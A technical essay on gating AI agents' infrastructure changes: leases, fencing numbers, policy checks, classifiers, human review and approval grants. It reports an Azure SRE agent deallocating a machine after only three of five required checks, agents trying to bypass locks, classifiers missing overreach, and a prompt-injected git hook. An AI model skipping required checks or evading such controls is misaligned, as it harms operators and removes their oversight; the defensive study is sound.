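Terraform's force-unlock command removes a lock manually. HashiCorp's *State Locking* warns that using it while somebody else holds the lock could allow several writers at once. Terraform also has an option to ignore locks altogether. An agent blocked by a lock may try to bypass it to finish its task, so operators should probably deny the agent access to both the command and the option. A lock also stops only the programs that check for it. Terraform's lock protects the state file, but an engineer can still change the same servers through the web console while an agent holds the lock.

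A *lease* is a lock that expires on its own, so a crashed holder can't block everybody forever. But a holder that has only paused can resume after its lease expires and write without noticing, as Kleppmann (2016) describes in *How to do distributed locking*.

A slow model can cause the same problem. Suppose one of the shop's agents takes a 30-second lease and reads that volume 12 is unattached. The model then needs 45 seconds to produce a plan. The lease expires, and a second agent takes a new one and attaches volume 12 to a server. Fifteen seconds after its lease ended, the first agent sends its request to delete the volume. The harness can shorten the gap by checking the lease just before sending, but the network can still delay the request after the check.

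Fencing numbers close this gap if the lock service gives each new holder a higher number. In an example from the software company Hazelcast, a program with number 1 pauses and loses its lock, another program writes with a higher number, and the target rejects the first program's late write. In the shop, the control plane would refuse the deletion because the second agent had already attached the volume with a higher number. If the second agent had only read the volume's settings, the control plane would not yet have received the higher number and would accept the deletion. The second agent would then be making plans that relied on a volume that no longer existed.

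The target also has to support fencing numbers. If it doesn't, an operator can have an execution gateway check them instead, but this protects only changes that pass through the gateway, and only if the gateway forwards them in the right order.

Leases that are too short cause a different problem, which prolonged the AWS outage. A system that manages AWS's physical servers keeps a lease with each one and renews it every few minutes. The renewals depended on DynamoDB, so many leases expired during the outage. Customers' existing virtual machines kept running, but AWS could not start new ones on servers without a lease. After DynamoDB recovered, the system had so many leases to set up again that they timed out before the work finished, and the retries made the queue longer. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system, and the last leases were restored three hours after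 DynamoDB recovered.

### Checking versions or checking conditions

With a version check, the target gives each object a version number and raises it at every change. If an agent reads volume 12 at version 17, it can ask the target to delete the volume only if the version is still 17. This catches changes made since the read by other agents, scripts or engineers using the web console, as long as the target checks the version and makes the requested change in one atomic step. The writers don't need to use locks or coordinate with each other.

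The drawback is that most changes to an object may have nothing to do with the agent's decision. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. They wrote 16 infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job or deleting a file, and introduced changes between the agent's read and its write. One operation promotes a snapshot, a saved copy of data, for wider use. Promoting it is unsafe if it fails a validation test in the meantime but still safe if somebody only adds an audit entry, even though both events raise the version number.

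In tests on a PostgreSQL database with scripted requests, the version check blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe. A check on conditions such as "validation passed" and "not yet promoted" blocked none of these safe actions. Neither check allowed an unsafe write in the cases that the conditions were written to cover. But when Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the conditions did not mention, all five got past the condition check.

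The timing of the check mattered as much as its content. When a program checked the conditions and then wrote in a separate step, and the state changed between the two, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same as with no check. Making the condition part of the write removed the problem and typically added 0.19 milliseconds per write, far less than the time the model takes to choose an action.

Zheng and colleagues also found that a version check can fail when the model itself writes the expected version number into its request, because it can get the number wrong. If the model reads version 17 but writes 18, and a dangerous change then raises the real version to 18, the check passes. Across three small models, this allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions. One of them, Phi-4-mini, miscopied the number in 43.7% of its requests, and 14.7% of its decisions led to unsafe writes. When the surrounding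 software recorded the number instead, there were no unsafe writes. Today's leading models would probably copy the number more reliably, but there is little reason to rely on them to do it.

Which check is better depends on the action. Deleting a volume is rare and hard to undo, so an operator can require that the volume's version be unchanged and accept some needless refusals, since the agent only has to look at the volume again after each one. If an object changes every few seconds, a version check might reject every change the agent attempts. The operator then has to list the conditions that matter and accept that the list may be incomplete.

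### Two safe drains that leave one node

*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) uses an example to explain why separate approvals are not enough. A service runs on three nodes (machines in a cluster) and needs at least two of them to handle its traffic. During maintenance, one agent wants to drain node A, which takes it out of service, and another wants to drain node B. Either drain alone would leave two nodes running, but both together would leave only one.

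Say that node A is at version 7 and node B is at version 12:

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the service | Three nodes available | Three nodes available |
| Check the effect of the drain | 3 − 1 = 2, which is enough | 3 − 1 = 2, which is enough |
| Check the version at the write | Node A is still at 7 | Node B is still at 12 |
| Result | Node A drains | Node B drains |

Both version checks pass because nobody else has changed node A or node B. Only node C remains, and the service is short of capacity. Database engineers call this *write skew*. Two writers read the same facts, change different objects, and together break a rule that each followed individually.

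Neither fencing numbers on the nodes nor a separate lock for each node would help, because each node receives only one write. Counting the available nodes again just before each drain makes the accident less likely, but both agents can still count three before either drain takes effect. The problem grows with the number of agents. If a service has ten nodes and needs eight, five agents can each drain one node, expecting nine to remain, and together leave only five.

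The repair is to give both agents a shared condition to pass. Let *a* be the number of available nodes and *m* the minimum, and keep both in one record for the whole service. Every drain has to perform this step atomically:

If *a* − 1 ≥ *m*, reduce *a* by 1 and drain the node. Otherwise, refuse.

Agent 1 arrives first. Its drain would leave 3 − 1 = 2 nodes, which meets the minimum, so it goes ahead and *a* becomes 2. Agent 2's drain would leave 2 − 1 = 1, which is below the minimum, so Agent 2 has to wait until node A is back. If the agents arrive at the same instant, the record still processes their requests one at a time. With ten nodes and a minimum of eight, the first two agents would pass and the other three would wait.

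A version check on the shared record can achieve the same result if every drain has to raise the record's version. Agent 2's check would then fail because Agent 1's drain had already changed the version. It would also fail after any unrelated change to the record, which is the kind of failure that Zheng and colleagues measured.

This is harder to do when the record is in one system and the nodes are in another, because a transaction in the first cannot include a change in the second. He and Yu acknowledge this limit in their design, and their tests cover only a single resource. An operator can still get most of the protection by running the steps in a safe order. The agent's gateway reserves capacity first by reducing *a*, then sends the drain, and raises *a* again only after confirming that the node is back in service. If the gateway crashes halfway, *a* is too low, which delays other maintenance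 but leaves the nodes running. If the response to a drain is lost, the reservation stays in place until somebody finds out what happened.

The shared record can also drift from the nodes' actual state. If an engineer drains a node by hand without updating the record, *a* will be too high. A crash has the same effect. If node C fails and the record still shows three available nodes, Agent 1's drain passes the test and leaves only node B. The record therefore needs regular updates from the nodes' health checks, and every drain, including manual ones, has to go through it.

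A node can fail during a drain even if the record is accurate. With three nodes and a minimum of two, any failure during maintenance leaves the service below its minimum, so an operator who wants to tolerate one needs a fourth node.

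## Deciding whether a proposed change should run

Version checks and fencing numbers can confirm that a volume is still in the state the agent read, but they can't determine whether to delete it. *Admission* is the decision, made outside the agent, on whether a proposed change may run. Microsoft bases this decision on the operation, its target and the evidence. Restarting a machine is a smaller step than deleting it, but restarting the only server that takes payments is more serious than restarting a spare test machine. If an agent proposes a restart because a machine has stopped responding, a check should already have confirmed that it has.

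### Three checks out of five

Microsoft had instructed its Azure SRE Agent to run five safety checks before deallocating a virtual machine (shutting it down and releasing its hardware). On one occasion, the agent had finished three when the logging service failed. The agent treated the case as a match for an earlier one in its memory, in which deallocation had been safe, and deallocated the machine.

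The agent had the authority to do this, so a narrower credential or a broker would not necessarily have stopped it. Two of the five results were missing. Only the agent's instructions required all five, and the agent acted through a route that Microsoft's approval policy did not cover. A program outside the agent could have counted the results and blocked the action.

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, write admission as four conditions that must all hold:

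Admit(*C*) = policy(*C*) and evidence(*C*, *E*) and assurance(*C*) and authority(*C*)

*C* is a structured proposal that states the target, what must be true beforehand, the expected result and how to roll the change back. *E* is the evidence attached to it. The policy condition holds if the rules permit this kind of change to this target. The evidence must exist, be recent and come from a trusted source. Assurance means the proposal has passed every review required for its level of risk, and authority means the permission to execute it is still valid. The Azure request would probably have met the policy and authority conditions, but would have failed the evidence condition.

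### Fixed rules

The cheapest check is a fixed rule that a program evaluates on every request. Open Policy Agent is a widely used open-source program for this, with its own rule language, Rego. InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation* uses it to control agents that apply Terraform plans. In condensed form, the main rule looks like this:

```
default allow := false

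allow if {
    input.action == "apply_infra"
    allowed_env[input.actor][input.env]
    registered[input.plan_hash]
    not endswith(input.plan_path, "-destroy.plan")
    in_change_window(input.time)
}
```

Every line inside the braces has to hold, or the default applies and the program refuses the request. The hash is a short fingerprint of the plan's contents, so an altered plan no longer matches the registered one. Suppose the online shop's agent, running as "sre-bot", submits a plan that deletes volume 12:

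| Condition | Value in the request | Holds? |
|---|---|---|
| The action is to apply a plan | apply_infra | Yes |
| This agent may change this environment | sre-bot, production | Yes |
| The plan is registered | Its hash is on the list | Yes |
| The plan does not destroy anything | free-space.plan | Yes |
| The time is within working hours | Tuesday, 11:00 in New York | Yes |

The program allows the deletion because the fourth condition checks only the file's name. InfoQ offers the code only as a demonstration, and this gap is easy to fix. Terraform can export a plan as structured data, so a rule can reject any plan that deletes a volume or a database, whatever the file is called.

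Even a short rule can differ from what its author meant. InfoQ's text gives the permitted hours as 9:00 to 17:00 UTC, but the code uses New York time, so a request at 20:00 UTC passes. Missing values can also produce the wrong result. In Rego, a condition such as `input.backup_ok` safely fails if the value is missing, but `not input.in_use` succeeds, so a volume whose status is unknown counts as unused.

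Fixed rules are fast and give the same answer every time. In He and Yu's prototype, decisions that needed only rules took a median of 1.84 milliseconds. But rules can judge only what the request contains. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a common command for rebuilding a program. It normally deletes temporary files, but a separate file lists what to delete, and in one of the paper's examples that list includes the source code.

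Wu and colleagues wrote 102 tasks in which the harm is hidden this way, inside a tool that an ordinary command runs. With no approval step, 71.6% of the tasks ended in harm. With CARE, which applies fixed rules and refers unclear cases to a model, 69.6% did.

### Rules that remember earlier actions

Whether a request is harmful can also depend on what the agent did before it. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) describes a company that wants to keep its server list private but lets its agent upload status reports to GitHub. The agent uploads a report, copies the server list over the report file, and uploads the file again. The second upload exposes the server list, but the two upload commands are identical, so a rule that considers each request alone has to treat them alike.

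Tether avoids this by keeping a label on every file, from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. The rule in this example is that the agent may upload only public files:

| Command | Report's label before | Decision | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allow | Public |
| Copy the server list over the report | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report | Sensitive | Refuse | Sensitive |

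A file made from several others gets a label at least as strict as the strictest of theirs, so passing data through more files does not remove the label. The agent also has a label, which becomes stricter when it reads something sensitive and carries over to whatever it writes afterward.

To find out what a command does, Tether runs it in a disposable layer on top of the file system. It records the program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, and holds outgoing network requests at a proxy. If the rules allow everything it recorded and held, Tether keeps the file changes and forwards the network requests. Otherwise it discards both. This method catches an upload hidden inside a script. Exactly which data went where can't be determined from system calls, so if a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether generally treats data as having passed from the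 first to the second.

The rules are written in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved that seven properties of their policy, such as secret data never reaching the agent, hold for action sequences of any length. The proofs do not cover the translation from system calls to actions. An agent told to find gaps in this translation succeeded in 40% of its attacks on an early version and none of those on the third.

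In the main evaluation, Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded sessions of coding agents from two benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 sessions that contained an attack it could model, and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). On the same sessions, Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews each action, caught 91.6% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless sessions. When they gave auto mode Tether's policy as text, it wrongly blocked 3.5% of the harmless sessions, fewer than Tether did, but caught 89.2% of the attacks.

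The perfect score applies only to sessions in which Tether could trace every action. It excludes background processes and database operations, both of which an operations agent needs. Tether can refuse all of them but cannot yet distinguish between them. The score also excludes attacks that break no rule about data or access, such as a harmful edit to a file the agent is allowed to change. Sistla and colleagues refined their policy by running it on benchmark sessions, so it would probably do somewhat worse on unfamiliar work.

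Infrastructure rules could also use memory to limit an agent to one node drain an hour, or to block it from deleting a volume if it has already shortened the backup retention period in the same task. Someone still has to anticipate each dangerous combination.

### A separate model that scores risk

A model can judge cases that no rule covers. Microsoft is building an independent guard that will score each proposed action on its operation, target and evidence, then let low-risk actions run if their evidence is current. Microsoft describes the guard as the least settled part of its design. More measurements exist for auto mode.

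According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reads and edits within the project skip the classifier, while most other actions go through its two stages. The first stage makes a fast yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about that action at more length. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools, so neither the agent's arguments for an action nor instructions planted in a log can reach the classifier.

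The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

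Hiding tool output from the classifier protects it, but also removes evidence it may need. A classifier built this way could not have detected that two of Azure's five checks had no result. Giving it the agent's logs would let an attacker insert text into its input through them. Trusted software can avoid this problem by collecting specific facts itself and passing them to the classifier. Anthropic has since done this for some commands. The classifier now receives the code repository's current status when it evaluates a command that could discard unsaved work.

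Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, applies the same idea to shell commands. It runs each command in a container without network access, gives a model a short report of what changed, and then keeps or reverses the result. They tested it on their 102 dangerous tasks and on 102 safe twins, which differ only in the hidden code. Without the report, the approving model had no way to tell a dangerous task from its safe twin, so it tended to block both. It let harm through in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the safe ones. With the report, these figures fell to 7.8% and 1.0%.

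Caper cannot rehearse deleting a cloud volume, because the effect happens outside the container and nothing there can reverse it. The nearest substitute is a Terraform plan, which lists the resources that would change but not the services that would fail as a result.

A score also has to lead to a decision. He and Yu use a weighted sum:

*R* = α*B* + β*P* + γ*D* + δ*I* + η*U*

The terms stand for blast radius, added privileges, data sensitivity, irreversibility and uncertainty. Engineers set the weights by replaying past incidents. The score and the operator's policy together determine which reviews a proposal needs. Restarting a service that stores no data needs only a check against fixed rules, a rollback also needs approval from a panel of models, and a firewall change needs human approval as well. No agent may delete audit logs, whatever the score. This ban is useful because low values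 for other terms can offset one very high value in a sum.

He and Yu tested the scheme on 500 proposals labelled by three engineers, using simulated targets. It assigned the same level of review as the engineers in 96.8% of attempts and required 68.2% fewer human approvals than sending every proposal to a person. It also admitted unsafe changes in 0.4% of attempts, and these would accumulate if an agent made hundreds of changes a day.

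### Whether a person should approve each risky change

Patel (2026), in *Zero Trust for Agentic Pipelines That Touch Cloud Production*, argues that agents should always seek human approval for risky actions and that each approval should be tied to a real person. One good reason for human approval is that an engineer may know something no log records, such as that a storage volume is unattached only because a colleague is moving it. Microsoft objects that if every meaningful action needs approval, a person is still operating the system manually.

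Microsoft also wants people to review irreversible, high-consequence actions, and for now it is at least as cautious as Patel. Its agent can read freely, but a person must approve every change, and deletions are blocked altogether. The open question is whether ordinary changes, such as restarts, should also need a person's approval. The answer depends partly on how well people review them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't show whether users review commands carefully, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% if only one command in 200 were harmful. In a more informative experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. One permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no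 harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers caught only 6 commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic sells the product that did well here. The testers were not working on their own projects, and an engineer responsible for a live database would probably read more carefully. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, versus 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their mode and may choose differently for different kinds of work.

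Other evidence suggests that reviewers' attention fades. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by agents. Reviewers generally scrutinised the code less over time, and among those whose approval rate changed noticeably, 65% came to approve more and 35% less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval.

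If attention is limited, asking for more approvals can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first *c* reviews and then tires. After *n* reviews, the chance of catching one is:

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *c*))

With *c* = 25, the reviewer is down to 20% after 65 reviews. In Turan's simulation of 125 mostly difficult actions, this reviewer missed 57% of the dangerous ones when sent everything, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Turan assumed the shape of this curve rather than measuring it. Anthropic's testers did get worse, but they were never close to catching everything.

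Despite its results with auto mode, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. By November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), so a team that wants manual review has to select it.

### What the reviewer needs to see

Some of these failures come from the prompt. In 31 of the file-damage reports, the user had approved a command whose effect was unclear from its text. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much a better prompt helps. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them harmful, with one of four displays:

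| Display | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The above, the user's original restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with relevant steps linked to their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

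Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Even with the short description, these volunteers did much better than Anthropic's testers, probably because reviewing was their whole task and half the requests were harmful. In production, harmful requests are rarer and easier to overlook.

For an infrastructure change, the reviewer needs the exact target, the difference from the current state, the evidence and the means of reversal. The prompt for deleting volume 12 might contain the following:

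| Item | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Target | Volume 12, production, online shop |
| Difference from current state | Deletes 1 volume holding 40 GB, last written to 11 minutes ago |
| Evidence | Unattached, confirmed 20 seconds ago; latest backup unknown, because the backup service did not respond |
| Means of reversal | Restore within 48 hours; none after that |

A volume that was written to 11 minutes ago is probably still in use, but a reviewer couldn't tell that from a prompt showing only the delete command and an identifier. Software outside the agent should supply details such as the last write time, because a mistaken agent would give the reviewer the same mistaken account that led it to propose the deletion.

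### Approving the plan or each command

Approving a whole plan takes less of a reviewer's time than approving each command, and people seem to review plans more carefully. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were probably turned down over style or scope rather than safety, but the rejections suggest that people read the plans.

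A plan also lets reviewers see how changes combine. A reviewer who sees "shorten backup retention" and "delete volume 12" on one page can connect them more easily than one who approves them an hour apart. However, an agent can change its plan after any step. Microsoft notes that its agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one incident, and that if people approve only the plan, everything after it runs unchecked.

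This is less of a problem if the plan lists exact changes. A program can check each later request against "delete volume 12 and enlarge volume 7 by 40 GB", but not against "free some disk space", which authorises almost anything. The gateway can then run only the changes that match and send any others back for review. No such list exists in advance for an investigation whose next step depends on what the agent finds. In that case, the agent can investigate with read access and submit a plan once it knows which changes it wants to make.

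### What a 90% check lets through

In an invented example, agents propose 10,000 changes in a month, and 50 of them are harmful. An automatic check catches 90% of the harmful changes and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Reviewers look at every change it flags.

- Harmful changes flagged: 50 × 0.90 = 45
- Harmful changes missed: 50 − 45 = 5
- Harmless changes flagged: 9,950 × 0.02 = 199
- Total sent to reviewers: 45 + 199 = 244

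Only 18% of the flagged changes are harmful, even though the check is right about 98% of the time, because harmless changes are far more common. Sistla and colleagues warn of the same effect in real deployments, where attacks are rare. If only 5 of the 10,000 changes were harmful, about 2% of the flags would be correct, and reviewers might soon learn to dismiss them.

The check still saves reviewers a lot of time. At 33 seconds each, 244 reviews take a little over two hours, while 10,000 would take 92 hours. But the 45 harmful changes it flags are stopped only if the reviewers refuse them. If the reviewers did as well as Hossain and colleagues' best group, they would refuse about 34, and 16 harmful changes would run, including the 5 the check missed. If they did only as well as Anthropic's testers, they would refuse about 6, and 44 of the 50 harmful changes would run.

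An operator can rely less on reviewers by refusing the worst categories of change outright, but this also blocks some legitimate work. The 5 missed changes never reach a reviewer, so careful reviewing can't stop them. If one of them deletes a database, the outcome depends on whether the database can be recovered.

### When evidence or the policy service is missing

Hossain and colleagues' monitor returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown", because a missing result is different from a good or a bad one. When it controls execution, it blocks changes that return "violation" or "unknown". For the Azure machine, it would have returned "unknown". Treating that as permission would make the check least effective during a failure, when it is most likely to be needed.

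The same question arises when the service that evaluates the rules is down. A system *fails closed* if it then refuses requests and *fails open* if it lets them through. Failing closed is usually better for an agent's changes, because the infrastructure stays as it was and people can still make changes through their own access.

Failing closed can also cause an outage. Google Cloud checks incoming API requests with a service called Service Control. On June 12, 2025, a new policy with blank fields spread worldwide within seconds and made the service crash repeatedly in every region, according to Google's report as quoted by Willison (2025). ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* cites Google's explanation that the faulty code had no error handling and no switch for enabling it gradually. Google promised to make these checks fail open, according to a copy of the report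 published by Ventrata. That makes sense for a service that checks every customer's ordinary requests, but it would be a poor rule for an agent's request to delete a database.

The outage also affected Google's status page, so Google could not post its first public notice for about an hour. Some customers lost the monitoring they ran on Google Cloud. An agent working for one of them would have had to fix a serious incident with little information about it.

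Waiting has a cost in such cases. If the shop's disk is about to fill up, refusing to act could stop it from taking orders. Let *p* be the chance that the missing check would have revealed a problem, *L* the loss if the change turns out to be wrong, and *D* the cost of waiting for a person. Running the change without the check makes sense only if:

*p* × *L* < *D*

Suppose the probability *p* that an action is wrong is 2%, and a 20-minute wait costs $2,000. If deleting the wrong volume costs $500,000, the expected loss is $10,000 and the agent should wait. If the agent could attach a temporary disk instead, and a mistake would cost $50, the expected loss is $1 and it should go ahead. But *p* is hard to estimate during an incident, because several things are often wrong at once. An operator should therefore decide in advance which actions may run on incomplete evidence. The gateway can keep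 a local copy of that short list so that it still works when the policy service is down.

In other emergencies, He and Yu would send changes through the same admission process, but with narrower permissions, approvals that expire quickly and a compulsory review afterwards. They accept that an outage may still force operators to bypass the process.

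## Carrying out only the change that was approved

An approval covers one particular change, but the change that reaches the control plane can be a different one. Suppose an engineer correctly approves an agent's request to drain a test node. He and Yu describe three faults that can still follow:

- The target changes. The agent presents the valid approval with a production database node in place of the test node.
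- Two tasks use one approval. Both present it at the same moment, and two separate checks both find it valid.
- The response goes missing. The agent can't tell whether the request worked, so it sends the request again. A second drain does no harm, but a repeated request to add three servers adds six.

All of these faults can happen without an attacker. A model can miscopy a node's name, as small models miscopied version numbers in Zheng and colleagues' tests. More careful review would not prevent them, since the reviewer made the right decision.

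### The gated queue

An execution gateway can prevent these faults if it controls the change from the approval until the control plane responds. A common design is a gated queue, where proposed changes wait until somebody or something releases them. If the online shop's agent proposes to enlarge volume 7 by 40 GB, the change would go through these steps:

1. The gateway freezes the proposal. It stores the exact operation, target and parameters, and computes a hash of them. Any later edit counts as a new proposal.
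2. The gateway holds the proposal, and nothing happens to the volume.
3. A rule, a model or a person approves the proposal. The approval includes the hash, so it fits no other change.
4. One worker claims the change by marking it as taken in a single atomic step. Other workers then skip it.
5. The worker checks that the approval is still valid and that volume 7 is still as the reviewer saw it.
6. The worker obtains a credential and sends the stored request.
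7. The worker records the result, even if the result is that it does not know what happened.

The sixth step only works if the worker sends what the gateway stored. InfoQ's demonstration gateway checks the hash of a Terraform plan and then queues the job, but the worker applies whatever configuration is in a fixed folder, without reading the plan or its hash. If somebody edits that configuration while the job waits, the worker applies the edited version under the old approval. InfoQ acknowledges that nothing ties the hash to what the worker runs, and recommends a catalogue of signed plans for larger organisations.

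### While a change waits

An approved change can wait in the queue for seconds or overnight, and the reasons for approving it may no longer hold when its turn comes. The simplest protection is an expiry time. *AgentCap* (2026) puts one in a signed token, along with the permitted action, the resource and the number of calls allowed. Any gateway can verify the signature without contacting the issuer, but it also has to check current records to find out whether somebody has revoked the token or used up its calls.

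The expiry time should depend on how quickly the evidence ages. If approvals last eight hours so that night-time proposals are still valid in the morning, a volume that was unattached at 03:00 may be in use at 09:00. A second look just before sending allows a longer wait. He and Yu's earlier broker sends a change only if:

Distance(*E*, *S*) ≤ ε

*E* is the evidence behind the approval, reduced to the facts that matter for this change, and *S* is the current state of those facts. The tolerance ε depends on the operation. For deleting a volume it should probably be zero, while a small rise in traffic is no reason to reject a request for more servers. If *E* and *S* differ by more than ε, the broker refuses the change, and the agent has to submit the proposal again.

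The broker can also cancel every outstanding approval at once, which is useful during a security incident. Each approval includes a counter value, and raising the counter makes all earlier approvals invalid. The broker caches the counter locally for five seconds, so a cancelled approval may still work for about that long.

Cancelling a single change is easy before a worker claims it. If the cancellation and the claim arrive together, both must try to update the same record, and only one can be allowed to succeed. After the request leaves the gateway, nobody can recall it, and the only remedy is another change that reverses the first.

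An infrastructure queue needs to store which steps depend on which, and stop when a required step fails. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a draft standard for agents that work on code repositories, instead requires the gateway to continue with the remaining operations when one fails. The gateway must also skip any damaged lines in the agent's list and process the rest. These rules suit comments and labels, which rarely depend on each other, but they could destroy data in an infrastructure queue. If the agent's list is "copy volume 12, then delete volume 12" and the copy fails, the gateway would go on to delete the only copy of the data.

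Rate limits can also delay a change. When GitHub's API rejects a request for exceeding the rate limit, the gateway retries after 60, 120 and 240 seconds. These waits total seven minutes, so an infrastructure gateway should recheck the target after each one. GitHub's gateway also sets its own limits on the agent, but they apply to each run separately, and simultaneous runs do not coordinate. With a limit of three changes per run, ten simultaneous runs can make thirty changes.

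### Holding the agent's output

GitHub and a research system called Kairos both hold back an agent's writes, but GitHub applies them after the agent has finished, whereas Kairos lets the agent keep working while its writes are pending.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes the first design. The agent runs in a job that can read the repository but not change it, so an attacker who takes over the agent gets no credential with write access. When the agent wants to open an issue (a ticket) or a pull request (a proposed code change), it calls a tool that only adds a line to a file. After the agent exits, a separate job with write permission reads the file. This job drops operations that the workflow's author did not allow, enforces limits such as three pull requests per run, removes secrets and unwanted links, and sends what remains.

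This design also makes it hard to swap the target. The write job takes the target from trusted settings and ignores any target the agent supplies, unless the author has explicitly let the agent choose.

Separating the jobs does not guarantee that a person reviews the output. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, a workflow can merge pull requests automatically if its author configures it that way. GitHub also runs a job that checks for leaked secrets and malicious code before the write job starts. In one mode, if this job detects a threat in a direct push to a pull request's branch, the gateway opens a separate pull request with a warning instead of pushing the change. It refuses suspicious merges.

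The drawback is that the agent never sees the effect of its writes. GitHub partly works around this with placeholders, which let an agent refer to an issue that does not exist yet. The write job fills in the number later. But an operations agent often has to know whether a restart fixed the fault before it can choose the next step.

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to keep an agent working while some of its actions await a decision. The agent runs in a microVM, and Kairos captures its file changes and network requests much as Tether does. Kairos then releases, refuses or defers each one according to a written policy. A separate model or a person decides the deferred ones later. Until then, the agent continues as if they had succeeded, using a stand-in response where it needs one.

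Waiting gives the judge more evidence. In one example, a set-up guide from the internet tells the agent to install a hook, a script that Git runs automatically before it saves a change. Many legitimate guides do the same, so Kairos holds the write and lets the agent continue. When the agent saves a change, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outsider. The policy blocks that request, and the judge then discards the hook. If Kairos had needed to decide at once, it would have had to either block legitimate hooks too or allow this one.

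Kairos reduced successful attacks on a GPT-4.1 agent from 47.0% to 2.7% on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Without attacks, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks, about the same as the 82.7% it completed without Kairos. When Hempel and colleagues refused everything that the policy could not approve by itself, instead of deferring those decisions, completion fell to 42.7%. Most of the security therefore came from the policy, while deferring decisions allowed the agent to keep completing its tasks.

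Open-ended tasks were harder because later steps depended on writes that Kairos was still holding. Under attack, the agent using Kairos completed 37.1% of them, compared with 55.5% for an undefended agent. Tasks that continued past one held action kept 90% of their success rate, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%. These benchmarks use simulated tools, so they are a better test of Kairos's decisions than of its isolation.

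An infrastructure agent would probably often have the same problem. If Kairos holds a request to create a server, the stand-in response cannot contain the server's address, because the server doesn't exist yet. If the judge later refuses the request, the model's input still contains the false success, so Kairos has to notify the agent that the action never happened. Holding the agent's files and scripts this way seems sensible, but changes whose results the agent needs should go through a gateway that approves or refuses them before the agent continues.

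### KedgeFlow's grant and allowance

He and Yu published KedgeFlow in October 2026 to close the gap between an approval and the request that follows it. After an approval, a trusted issuer signs a *grant*, which is a limited permission for one stated action on one stated target. The agent presents the grant along with its request, and the gateway refuses the request if any part differs. With invented values, a grant to drain a test node might include these parts:

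| Part of the grant | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | The shop's operations agent | Use by another program |
| Action and parameters | Drain node test-3, at version 7 | A swapped target |
| Identity of the resource | The test-3 created on March 3 | Use on a newer node with the same name |
| Gateway | The gateway for the shop's cluster | Use at a different gateway |
| Limits | Valid until 11:05, under policy version 12 | Use after the rules have changed |
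| Allowance | Number 88 | A second use |

The same request can be written in several ways, for instance with its fields in a different order, so the issuer and the gateway convert every record into one standard form before they sign or compare it. The gateway also rejects duplicate and unknown fields, because two programs might interpret them differently.

A grant is only a signed document, so an agent can copy it and present both copies, each with a genuine signature. KedgeFlow therefore keeps a separate *allowance* for each approved change in etcd, a shared database replicated across several machines, and the gateway has to use up the allowance before it can act. If an unused grant needs replacing, the new grant refers to the same allowance and the old one stops working.

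The gateway handles a request in this order:

1. It verifies the signature, the caller and every detail of the request.
2. It claims the allowance. A single transaction checks that the allowance is unclaimed, that this is the current grant and that the policy has not changed, and then marks the allowance as claimed.
3. It exchanges the caller's credential for one that works only on the target.
4. It checks the claim and the policy again, in a second transaction that authorises the dispatch.
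5. It dispatches the request, meaning that it sends it to the target.
6. It records the result.

Because the claim comes before the credential exchange, a worker that loses the race never receives a credential. The second check is needed because the policy may have changed during the exchange. If the exchange fails, the allowance stays used, and the agent needs a new approval. This wastes some approvals but avoids the need for a rule for returning allowances, which could go wrong.

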